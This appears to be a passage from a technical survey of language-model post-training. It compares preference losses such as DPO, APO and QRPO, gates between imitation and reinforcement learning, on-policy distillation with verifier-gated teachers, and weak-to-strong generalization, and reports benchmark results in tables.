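| On-policy | The better of two answers by Llama | The worse one |
| Revised | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer |
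| Unrevised | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer |

They trained for 18 passes over each dataset and tested the model after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before this training. The table gives the change in percentage points after the best pass, with the average over all 18 in brackets:

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
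|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | +1.10 (−0.74) | +0.80 (−1.99) | +2.70 (+0.64) |
| On-policy | +4.00 (+0.56) | +4.65 (+0.02) | +3.65 (+1.60) |
| Revised | +0.55 (−1.68) | +7.65 (+2.93) | −1.05 (−5.22) |
| Unrevised | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −6.50 (−12.51) |

Most of UltraFeedback's chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama, so the theory favours APO-down on the off-policy dataset. APO-down scored highest there and was the only method, including SFT, with a positive average. With a paired version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss that pushes the chosen answer's shift above zero, the model scored a point below where it started, even after its best pass.

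When trained on revised answers that were better than Llama's own, APO-zero beat APO-down by 8.70 points. APO-zero improved Llama by 7.65 points, closing 45% of the gap with GPT-4-turbo. DPO gained almost nothing from the same pairs.

The evidence for APO-zero on better answers is much stronger than the evidence for APO-down on worse ones. Each result comes from one training run, and picking the best of 18 passes favours lucky scores. On a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, the best off-policy results were nearly equal, at 4.80 points for APO-down, 4.65 for APO-zero and 4.30 for DPO. APO-down still had the highest average, at 3.52 points against 2.85 for DPO and 1.26 for APO-zero. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, DPO gained 2.94 points and APO-down 2.40, while APO-zero lost 2.42. These results support the advice not to raise the likelihood of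 worse answers, but they are weaker evidence on whether deliberately lowering it is better than ordinary DPO.

On-policy pairs are a borderline case because the better of two answers by the same model is only slightly above that model's average. On both versions of the test, APO-zero had the best single pass and APO-down had the best average.

Other studies have compared APO-zero with DPO but have not tested APO-down. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 34.0% with APO-zero and 34.4% with DPO, a difference well within the standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

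Vu and colleagues tested whether speech generation improves when preference training makes the chosen answers more likely. When the chosen answers were human recordings, DPO made them less likely and the model's word error rate rose from 3.87% to 4.59%, while APO-zero made them more likely and the rate fell slightly, to 3.73%. When a stronger speech model supplied the chosen answers, DPO again made them less likely, but the error rate fell to 3.27%, about the same as with APO-zero. With a different student model, APO-zero made the human recordings more likely, but the error rate rose from 9.50% to 11.78% on one test and fell on another. Developers therefore have to test what the model generates to judge a preference loss, because whether the chosen answers became more or less likely doesn't reliably show whether the output improved.

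In the same experiments, APO-zero had the practical advantage of being less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the error rate after DPO from 4.59% to 29.78% but barely changed it after APO-zero.

### When better answers still do harm

The unrevised dataset is an exception to the rule that APO-zero suits data whose chosen answers are better than the model's own. GPT-4-turbo wrote every chosen answer, so most should have met that condition. Yet every preference loss left the model worse than it started, even after the best pass, while SFT on the same chosen answers raised the score by 2.45 points.

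D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the two answers. A revision keeps most of the original text and changes what needs improving, while an independent answer also differs in wording, structure and length. The word lists of the two answers overlapped by 43% in revised pairs and 24% in unrevised ones. A model can lower a preference loss by learning any feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected answers, such as GPT-4-turbo's style. SFT also copies the style, but it has no rejected answer to move away from.

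The researchers could not have spotted the problem from the likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers. On new pairs, these moved in very similar ways whether the model was trained on revised or unrevised data, although the test scores were completely different.

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) found a similar effect when the label depended only on which model wrote the answer. They paired answers by Gemma-2-9B with answers by the weaker Mistral-7B. When they always marked Gemma's answer as chosen, DPO lowered a small Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%. When they used a reward model to label the better answer in each pair, DPO instead raised the win rate to 20.0%. The reward model scored Mistral's answer higher in roughly 30% of pairs, so some of the harm may have come from wrong labels. But Gemma's answers also differed consistently in style, such as using more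 emojis, and the trained model learned these differences.

Whether the chosen answer is better or worse than the model's own can therefore suggest which loss to use only if the pair also isolates a useful difference. SFT doesn't require that difference, but it needs a chosen answer worth copying.

### Dropping pairs that the model has overtaken

Filtered DPO, from Morimura and colleagues, uses the ordinary DPO loss but, before each pass, drops the pairs whose chosen answers score below a new answer from the current model. The researchers tested it on models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, the chosen answer was the better of two samples in half of the pairs and the best of 16 in the other half. At both sizes, filtered DPO on this mixture performed about as well as ordinary DPO on best-of-16 pairs alone. When the 160-million-parameter model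 trained only on better-of-two pairs, filtering still improved the result by 4.1%, with a standard error of 1.9%.

The largest model trained on dialogues in which either 25% or 50% of the answers came from the original dataset and the model itself wrote the rest. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those from before preference training:

| Goal | Original answers in the data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, filtered DPO |
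|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 25% | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness | 50% | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Harmlessness | 25% | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| Harmlessness | 50% | 85.6% | 95.5% |

In a small blind comparison on the data with 25% original answers, people preferred filtered DPO's answers 66% of the time for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness. Filtered DPO took 2.5 days overall, compared with 2.8 for ordinary DPO, because its dataset shrinks as training goes on.

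In all these datasets, the chosen answers were on average better than the model's at the start of training. The experiments therefore show that dropping pairs helps as a model catches up with its supervisor, but they do not test a supervisor whose answers are mostly worse than the model's from the beginning, as in the off-policy UltraFeedback pairs.

The filter's chance errors also add up, because it compares each chosen answer with a single sample and never restores dropped pairs. Suppose a chosen answer is better than 90% of what the model writes and the reward model makes no mistakes. The pair has a 90% chance of surviving one pass but only a 43% chance of surviving eight, even if the model does not improve. Comparing the chosen answer with the average of several samples and rechecking the full dataset before every pass would fix this, but would require generating more text.

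The reward model causes a different problem because it learns from the same pairs that it later filters. It was trained to score every chosen answer above the rejected one, so it may overrate some chosen answers. Morimura and colleagues found that the filter caught a smaller share of the bad pairs as training went on. They explain that the reward model makes the same mistakes on every pass, so pairs with overrated chosen answers stay in the dataset and make up a growing share of it.

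A larger reward model gave worse results than a smaller one, and the researchers did not establish why. Dropping a pair only when the model's own answer won by a clear margin meant that a larger share of the dropped pairs were bad, but more bad pairs stayed in the training data, and the final model was usually worse.

### Why the margin between two answers is not enough

Other preference losses use quality scores without scoring any of the model's own answers. They look at the margin $m$, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the quality gaps of the two answers and $\bar r$ is the average score of the model's own, then

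$$m = (g_w + \bar r) - (g_l + \bar r) = g_w - g_l$$

The model's level cancels out. The pair worth 8 and 6 has a margin of 2 whether the model usually writes 5s or 9s.

Offset DPO (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an offset $\Delta$ that grows with the margin. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(h_w - h_l - \Delta)$, so training must separate two answers by more when the margin between them is larger. With $\Delta = 2$, the initial push on each answer is 0.88 instead of DPO's 0.5. β-DPO instead adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of pairs.

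Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO) turns the margin into a target probability. In its simplest form, a margin of 2 gives a target of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ and a margin of 0.2 gives a target of 0.55. The initial push is the target minus 0.5, which is 0.38 for the larger margin and 0.05 for the smaller. The push reaches zero when $h_w - h_l$ equals the margin, so the model does not keep separating two answers of nearly equal quality.

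These changes can limit the damage from uncertain labels, but they all act on the difference $h_w - h_l$, so both answers may still become more or less likely, as with DPO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe such methods as controlling how much a model should change, while APO controls the direction.

A model can still learn from the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers when the preferred answer is worse than its own. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen models of different sizes and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter student with DPO. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the average difference in score grew to about 0.55 points, after which larger differences had little further effect.

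The main exceptions were datasets whose answers were far from the student's level. When the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the student, the gain was smaller than the margin predicted. In the two datasets that made the student worse, both the chosen and rejected answers came from much stronger models. But level can't be the whole explanation, because training the student to prefer a 32-billion-parameter model's answers over a 14-billion-parameter model's didn't make it worse, although both models are much stronger than the student.

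A large margin can also come with many irrelevant differences. Huang and Goyal therefore divide a version of the margin by the distance between the answers, measured by how many tokens differ and how far apart their log-likelihoods are under the starting model. Across the datasets they tested, the improvement in win rate correlated at 0.43 with the margin alone and at 0.59 with this ratio. The ratio could help identify pairs like GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers, but it doesn't show whether the chosen answer is better than the model's.

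### Choosing the loss for each pair

Even in the off-policy dataset, where APO-down did best, about a fifth of the chosen answers came from models at least as strong as Llama, and APO-down lowers the likelihood of these answers too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the loss pair by pair, but there seems to be no published experiment that does this.

A rule based on the quality gap would need to handle three cases. If the chosen answer is better than the model's average and the rejected one is worse, APO-zero fits. If both are worse, APO-down fits. If both are better, neither does, because both losses lower the rejected answer. A mirror image of APO-down would fill the gap:

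$$L_{\text{up}} = -\sigma(h_l) - \sigma(h_w - h_l)$$

With this loss, the upward and downward pushes on the rejected answer's probability cancel at first, and that probability begins to rise once the chosen answer's has risen. The weak model, whose own answers score 5, could then learn from both the 8 and the 6, and more from the 8. Nobody appears to have tested this loss either. A rule with three cases also depends on getting the signs of two quality gaps right, and mistakenly making a good answer less likely could be the most harmful error.

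Adaptive Preference Optimization, from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), has a similar name but uses a different signal, the likelihood of the preferred answers. It trains on a weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses. SFT dominates early, while the preferred answers are still unlikely, and DPO takes over as they gain probability. The weighting doesn't account for quality, so if a strong model assigns low probability to a preferred answer because the answer is poor, the method begins by imitating it.

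The closest tested alternative, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), uses the quantiles from the discussion of importance weights to set a target for each answer separately. For an answer with quantile $q$, the method trains the model towards

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{q}{\beta} - \log Z, \qquad Z = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, multiplied by $\beta^2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are:

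| Share of the model's answers that score no higher | Target probability compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1/300 |
| 50% | about 1/15 |
| 77% | unchanged |
| 90% | 3.7 times |
| 99% | 9 times |

Training can therefore raise the probability of two answers to the same prompt, lower both, or raise one and lower the other, depending on how good they are compared with the model's own. The break-even point is well above the median because probabilities sum to one, so the best answers can become much more likely only if most others become less likely. An answer slightly better than the model's average has a positive quality gap, but QRPO would still lower its probability. A larger $\beta$ lowers the break-even point, which is 54% at $\beta = 1$.

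The estimate of $q$ can be very coarse. With one sample from the starting model, the estimate is either 0 or 1, so QRPO makes the same yes-or-no comparison as filtered DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is then either ten times the starting probability or about 1/2,200 of it. In the experiments, one to three samples were still enough for the best chat models.

The most informative comparison is with REBEL, which uses the same reward model but fits the difference between two answers' shifts to the difference between their scores. On UltraFeedback, these were the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval:

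| Starting model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 18.1% | 9.8% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 27.2% | 13.4% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO beat REBEL on both models, which suggests that it helps to know how good each answer is, not just how far apart two answers are. QRPO beat DPO only on the Llama model.

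These results do not settle how to use a supervisor's answers when they are worse than the model's own. UltraFeedback's answers were generally worse than those of the two starting models, as the drop after SFT suggests. Each method could train either on the dataset's answers or on new ones that the model wrote and the reward model scored. On UltraFeedback, most methods did best when they trained on the model's own answers instead of the supervisor's.

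## When should a model imitate a supervisor and when should it learn from its own attempts?

A model gains most from imitation on problems where the supervisor succeeds and the model fails. Once some of the model's own attempts succeed, it can learn from those instead. Several methods choose between imitation and learning from attempts with a gate, a rule that determines for each example whether to use the supervisor's signal or which loss to apply. Most of these gates test only the model or only the supervisor, so they cannot identify which is better at a given problem.

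### A filter for robot demonstrations

Robotics researchers faced this choice before language-model developers did. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move and stack blocks. An arm that moves at random almost never grasps a block, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. They recorded 100 demonstrations by people who controlled the arm in virtual reality. These people sometimes dropped blocks, and copying all their actions would have limited the arm to their level of skill.

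The method trains two networks. The policy $\pi(s)$ chooses an action in each state $s$, and the critic $Q(s, a)$ estimates the total future reward if the arm takes action $a$ and then follows its own policy. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. It also learns to imitate the demonstrator's actions $a_i$, but only where the critic rates them above its own:

$$L = \sum_i \|\pi(s_i) - a_i\|^2 \; \mathbf{1}\big[\,Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\,\big]$$

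The last factor, called the Q-filter, is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the critic values the demonstrator's action at −12 and the policy's action at −15, the policy imitates the demonstrator. If the policy later finds an action the critic values at −10, it stops imitating in that state. The difference between the two values is the quality gap for a single action, with the critic's value as the quality score. No average is needed because this policy always chooses the same action in a given state.

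When it was rewarded only for a finished tower, the arm learned to stack three blocks 99% of the time, compared with 1% for imitation alone and 0% for reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Most of this gain came from combining imitation with reinforcement learning. When Nair and colleagues removed the filter and imitated every demonstrated action, the arm learned the three-block task more slowly. On taller towers, the filter gave mixed results. They suggest that training on these towers, where the arm earned a reward for each block it placed, depended less on the demonstrations and so was less sensitive to their flaws.

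Later work found two weaknesses in the filter. According to *SCAPE* (2021), its all-or-nothing switch tends to make the gradients oscillate, which can stop the policy from settling. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the filter did worse in every test than an imitation weight that shrinks gradually during training. The paper attributes this to the abrupt switch and to a critic that misjudges actions early in training. These misjudgements may also favour the policy, because it searches for actions with high estimated values and so tends to find ones that the critic overrates. The filter would then turn off imitation too soon.

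### Imitating only where the model fails

When answers can be checked, a language model can attempt each question several times and have a verifier count the correct answers, so it doesn't need a critic. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) introduces Hybrid Post-Training, which samples eight answers to each question and calculates the share $P$ that are correct. If $P$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma$, the model trains on the supervisor's solution with SFT. Otherwise it trains on its own eight answers with reinforcement learning.

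The researchers set $\gamma = 0$ for Qwen models, so these models imitate the supervisor only if all eight attempts fail. Reinforcement learning would have no effect in that case, since all eight attempts earn the same reward. For a weaker Llama model, they set $\gamma = 2/8$, so it also imitates after one or two successes.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's ability, so the same question can fall on either side of the threshold:

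| Model's true success rate | Chance of imitation, $\gamma = 0$ | Chance of imitation, $\gamma = 2/8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 96% |
| 30% | 6% | 55% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 14% |

The method did better than SFT, reinforcement learning or one followed by the other. It also beat LUFFY, which adds the supervisor's solutions to the group of answers used in reinforcement learning. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

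| Training | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 36.9 | 5.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.1 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.5 | not tested | not tested |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 34.7 | 13.2 |
| Hybrid Post-Training | 52.7 | 41.9 | 18.2 |

On a set of 500 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Hybrid Post-Training solved 58 that the model trained only with reinforcement learning missed, and missed 15 that the reinforcement-learning model solved. The difference was largest on the hardest problems. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem on three competition benchmarks, Hybrid Post-Training also solved the most problems at least once overall.

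Early in training, the gate assigns most questions to imitation because the model fails them. As the model improves, more questions move to reinforcement learning, and the share of imitation settles at a low level. The 1.5-billion-parameter model spent longer mostly imitating than the 7-billion-parameter one. The gate adjusts this timing automatically, whereas with separate stages a developer would have to guess when each model is ready to switch.

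A large quality gap is not enough reason to imitate the supervisor when the model sometimes finds the answer itself. In the threshold experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9 with $\gamma = 0$, 38.7 with $\gamma = 1/8$ and 39.0 with $\gamma = 2/8$. Raising the threshold lowered the score even though the gap is 7/8 when the supervisor's solution is correct and the model solves a question one time in eight. The gap compares imitation with leaving the model as it is, but the gate chooses between imitation and reinforcement learning, which can learn from a single success. Lv and colleagues tested the thresholds on only one model, and their choice of a higher threshold for Llama suggests that weaker models benefit from more imitation.

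Hybrid Post-Training never checks the supervisor's solution. If the supervisor makes a mistake on a hard question, the model's own failures on that question switch on imitation, and the model imitates the mistake at full strength. Wen and colleagues' weights have the same flaw. It is easy to fix for mathematics, because the verifier that scores the model's answers can also check the supervisor's.

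### Entropy gives the opposite advice

*SRFT*, short for supervised reinforcement fine-tuning, uses the model's uncertainty instead of its success rate. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, train on the supervisor's solutions and the model's own attempts at the same time, and multiply the SFT loss by

$$w = 0.5\, e^{-H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads its probability over more tokens. A model that is certain gets a weight of 0.5, one that is split evenly between two tokens gets 0.25, and one split evenly among ten gets 0.05.

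An uncertain model therefore imitates less, to limit the damage when the supervisor's writing differs greatly from its own. But models are often uncertain on problems they can't solve, and Hybrid Post-Training imitates most on those problems. Entropy also gives the same weight to a confidently right model and a confidently wrong one, although only the wrong one needs the supervisor.

Fu and colleagues reported that their method averaged 59.5% on five mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 54.3% for SFT and 54.5% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In an ablation, replacing the entropy-based imitation weight $w$ with a constant 1 lowered the average from 59.1% to 55.1%. Because $w$ is never above 0.5, this change at least doubled the weight on imitation, so some of the gain could have come from imitating less overall. A constant weight of about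 0.3 would have been a fairer comparison.

Lv and colleagues compared Hybrid Post-Training with their own version of SRFT, because the official SRFT code was not public. On the five benchmarks also used in the SRFT paper, Hybrid Post-Training averaged 58.9% and their version of SRFT averaged 49.9%, almost ten points below the score reported in that paper. Each method scores about 59% when its own developers test it, so the published results do not show which is better.

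### On-policy distillation

In the methods so far, the supervisor writes a solution for the model to copy. On-policy distillation uses a supervisor to score the model's own writing instead. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer $y$. A teacher model then reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The training signal for token $t$ is

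$$A_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the student and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training makes a token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. With $\beta = 1$, a token to which the student gave a probability of 20% and the teacher 60% has a signal of $\log 3$, or +1.10. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher 5%, the signal is −2.30.

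On-policy distillation has an advantage over both SFT and reinforcement learning because it gives each token of the student's own answer a separate signal. SFT trains the student only on text the supervisor wrote, so the student doesn't learn what to do after one of its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning does use the student's text, but a verifier gives the whole answer one score, which every token shares. *Verify Before You Distill* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy distillation can bring a student to its teacher's accuracy about ten times faster than reinforcement learning.

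The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Averaged over the student's answers, the signal pushes the student to concentrate on the answers to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. A confidently wrong teacher therefore pushes the student strongly toward wrong answers.

### Checking the teacher first

*Verify Before You Distill* introduces Teacher-Gated On-Policy Distillation, which tests the teacher on each prompt before using its signal. The teacher attempts the problem three times, and a verifier checks the attempts. If at least two are correct, the student learns only from the teacher's token scores. Otherwise, the student learns through reinforcement learning, using only the verifier's scores on its own four answers.

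For a teacher that is right with probability $p$, the gate opens with probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$. More attempts make the decision more reliable, but only slowly:

| Teacher's true success rate | Gate opens, 2 of 3 correct | Gate opens, 3 of 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |

The teacher's own confidence would be an easier test. To see whether it would work, the researchers collected ten teacher answers to each of 2,400 prompts in mathematics and in code. They measured how well confidence separated reliable prompts, which the teacher answered correctly at least 70% of the time, from unreliable ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen reliable prompt has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unreliable one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.73 for mathematics and 0.51 for code, where the teacher was about as confident on unreliable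 prompts as on reliable ones.

The researchers trained students with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters on mathematics, code and instruction following. For each subject, the teacher was a copy of the same starting model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

| | 4 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9 | 58.7 |
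| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| Teacher-gated distillation | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| The teachers themselves | 57.6 | 64.9 |

Gating improved the average in every subject at both model sizes. The improvement was clearest on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where ordinary distillation raised the larger model's score only from 60.0 to 60.2, while gated distillation raised it to 64.0, above the teacher's 62.7. The advantage over other refinements of distillation was less certain. At the smaller size, TrOPD, which limits the teacher's influence on tokens where teacher and student disagree strongly, averaged 56.5, within 0.2 points of the gated model.

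Another experiment used five teacher attempts and varied how many had to be correct. Scores on all three mathematics benchmarks peaked when the gate required three. When it required all five, the student scored 52.0 on one competition benchmark, below the 54.3 from ordinary distillation. A teacher that is right 80% of the time gets all five right only 33% of the time, so the stricter gate discards much good teaching.

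The gain may come from ignoring an unreliable teacher or from the reinforcement learning that replaces it. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested a version that only skips prompts on which the teacher fails the check. For the smaller model on mathematics, ordinary distillation averaged 62.2, skipping those prompts averaged 63.5, and using reinforcement learning on them averaged 64.7, so each part contributed about half of the gain. When one small model learned all three subjects together, skipping did better than reinforcement learning (55.0 against 54.5), and training without a gate scored 53.4.

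The student could often learn through reinforcement learning from prompts on which the teacher failed, because its own attempts included both correct and incorrect answers to compare. On rejected mathematics prompts, 79% of the smaller student's groups of answers contained both, as did 85% of the larger student's.

The gate runs the extra teacher attempts while the student writes, when the teacher's processors would sit idle in ordinary on-policy distillation. In one matched comparison, training steps took only 5.9% longer.

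### When the teacher and the verifier disagree

A teacher can solve a problem reliably and still misjudge a particular answer to it. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes two such failures. The student may solve the problem correctly by a method the teacher would rarely use, and distillation then trains the student away from that solution. Or the student may make a mistake to which the teacher also assigns high probability, so the teacher's signal does not correct it.

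Their gate works on individual answers. Let $L_T$ and $L_S$ be the log-likelihoods of the whole answer under the teacher and the student. Adding up the token signals $A_t$ gives $\beta(L_T - L_S)$, so the sign of $L_T - L_S$ shows whether the teacher pushes the answer up or down overall. The gate keeps an answer only if that direction agrees with the verifier:

| Student's answer | Teacher's overall push | Gate |
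|---|---|---|
| Correct | Up | Keeps it |
| Correct | Down | Drops it |
| Wrong | Up | Drops it |
| Wrong | Down | Keeps it |

In practice, an answer counts as "correct" if it scored above the average of the student's attempts at that problem. If every attempt is correct, none scores above average, so the rule as written treats them all as wrong. It then keeps the correct answers whose probability the teacher lowers, which is the first failure the gate was meant to prevent.

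Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and tested it on six benchmarks. With answers limited to about 1,000 tokens, its average score was 44.0 after ordinary distillation and 46.9 with the gate. With about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 50.9 and 53.7. With the shorter limit, however, the student's score on an instruction-following test fell from 52.1 before training to 48.6 with the gate and 46.3 with ordinary distillation.

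*Verify Before You Distill* also tested this method. The method beat ordinary distillation at 4 billion parameters, averaging 56.3 against 54.6, but not at 35 billion, where it scored 62.1 against 62.4. One difference between the experiments is that *Verify Before You Distill* used teachers the same size as their students, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a teacher about nine times larger than its student.

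### Comparing the supervisor with the model

Hybrid Post-Training measures only how well the model does, and teacher gating measures only how well the teacher does. Neither measures the quality gap, which is the teacher's success rate minus the model's. This omission matters when the model and teacher are both weak or both strong. The table shows how often each gate would choose the supervisor, using $\gamma = 0$ for Hybrid Post-Training and two correct attempts out of three for the teacher gate.

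| Model's success rate | Teacher's success rate | Quality gap | Hybrid Post-Training imitates | Teacher gate opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | +0.85 | 66% | 97% |
| 5% | 30% | +0.25 | 66% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 66% | 1% |
| 90% | 70% | −0.20 | 0% | 78% |

Both gates usually give a sensible result in the first row. In the second, the teacher gate usually rejects a teacher that is six times as likely to succeed as the model. Falling back on reinforcement learning helps little there, because all four of the model's attempts fail 81% of the time, which gives it nothing to learn from. In the third row, Hybrid Post-Training often trains the model to imitate a supervisor that is almost always wrong, unless someone has checked the solution. In the last row, the teacher gate usually accepts the teacher even though the model is better.

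The Q-filter compares the teacher with the model, but it needs a learned critic to do so. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also compare the two, using likelihoods instead of success rates. Their gate can detect when the teacher pushes the model in the same direction as the verifier on one answer, but this doesn't show whether the teacher would have solved the problem.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the gap between a student and a frozen teacher as the teacher's success rate minus the student's. The student learns to repair software bugs introduced by another model. The student and teacher each attempt a repair four times, and tests check the results. If the student fails every time and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student imitates the teacher's successful repairs. The student then tries again, and reinforcement learning trains it on the tasks where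 it now succeeds sometimes, but less often than the teacher.

A preliminary test showed that the student needed a teacher. The student failed every attempt on 47 of 63 generated tasks and succeeded every time on three, which left only 13 suitable for reinforcement learning. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 at least once, and nine at least twice. After the student had trained by imitation for 12 steps, the researchers retested it on five tasks it had always failed. It solved three of them on some attempts, which made those three suitable for reinforcement learning.

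After the full training, the student's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. On TerminalBench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal and was not part of training, it rose from 11.0% to 17.2%. A similar method with the same teacher but without the gap rule reached 29.9% and 14.7%. That method also lacked a reward for the injector to create tasks the student can learn from, so the comparison does not isolate the gap rule's contribution.

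It is less clear why reinforcement learning should require a positive gap between teacher and student. The student learns from its own successes and failures, so it could surpass the teacher on tasks where the two perform equally well. Estimates of the gap are also noisy. If both succeed half the time, the teacher still comes out ahead in 36% of comparisons based on four attempts each.

### Several teachers, and tasks without a verifier

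A developer with several teachers can weight them instead of accepting or rejecting one. In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) test each teacher 16 times on every training problem, exclude the unreliable ones, and give the rest weights that grow exponentially with their success rates. If two teachers succeed 90% and 60% of the time, the first gets 77% of the weight. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student scored between 2% and 8% higher, in relative terms, than the best single teacher in mathematics, code and instruction following.

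*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) weights its teachers separately at each token, without a verifier. The teachers are all specialised copies of one model. A teacher gets more weight where its predictions have moved furthest from the original model's, relative to that teacher's usual distance. The student closed 91.5% of the gap between its starting score and the score of the right specialist for each subject, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative that also used no subject labels. The distance shows where a teacher has specialised, but a teacher that learned something false would also have moved away from the original model.

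Agreement among a model's own answers can also substitute for a verifier. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) uses one model as both a tutor, which sees the source document, and a student, which doesn't. The tutor answers each question eight times, and the student learns from the question only if at least four of those answers agree. On 50 held-out questions, the student's accuracy rose from 46% to 62%, a gain of only eight questions. The tutor's eight attempts are also likely to share mistakes, because they come from the same model. If it misreads the document the same way each time, its answers agree and the student learns the error.

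Apart from these two methods, all the gates for language models in this section rely on a verifier, and the results come from mathematics, code and instructions that a program can check. Advice, explanations and most other open-ended requests have no such test. A developer could use a reward model there, but the one-sided gates would be hard to adapt because a fixed reward-model score, unlike "at least two correct answers out of three", does not mean the same thing on every prompt.

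A gate that compares the supervisor's score with the model's on the same prompt avoids this problem. It could also replace the abrupt switch with the $\exp(g/\beta)$ weights from importance weighting, which change smoothly as the gap $g$ passes zero.

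## What works when the supervisor is weaker than the model?

A model that outperforms its supervisor learns best when it isn't trained to match every label. It can keep its own answer where the two disagree, label some questions itself, or learn only from the supervisor's most reliable labels. On several tasks, a model trained on a weak supervisor's most reliable labels did about as well as one trained on true labels. But the filter that picked those labels had learned from true labels on similar questions, and it mostly kept easy examples.

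This case matters for alignment because people already supervise models that outperform them at some tasks. A reviewer who cannot follow a million lines of code cannot reliably judge whether the code is safe to run. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh describes two responses. One strengthens the supervisor, for example by letting reviewers ask a model to criticise the answers they are comparing. The other leaves the supervisor weak but changes training so that the model learns what the supervisor intended without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Ansh suggests combining them, for instance by training only on comparisons in which an assisted reviewer felt confident.

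### Small models in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by replacing the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained the small model on true labels for half of a dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels, to find out how well it could do. The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

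$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the larger model with true labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

With models from the GPT-4 family, students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by varying amounts. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, the largest student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap with the smallest supervisor, and often more than half with larger ones. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. On the task closest to alignment practice, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

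The students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This fits Li and Cai's point that a student does not have to learn every error in its labels.

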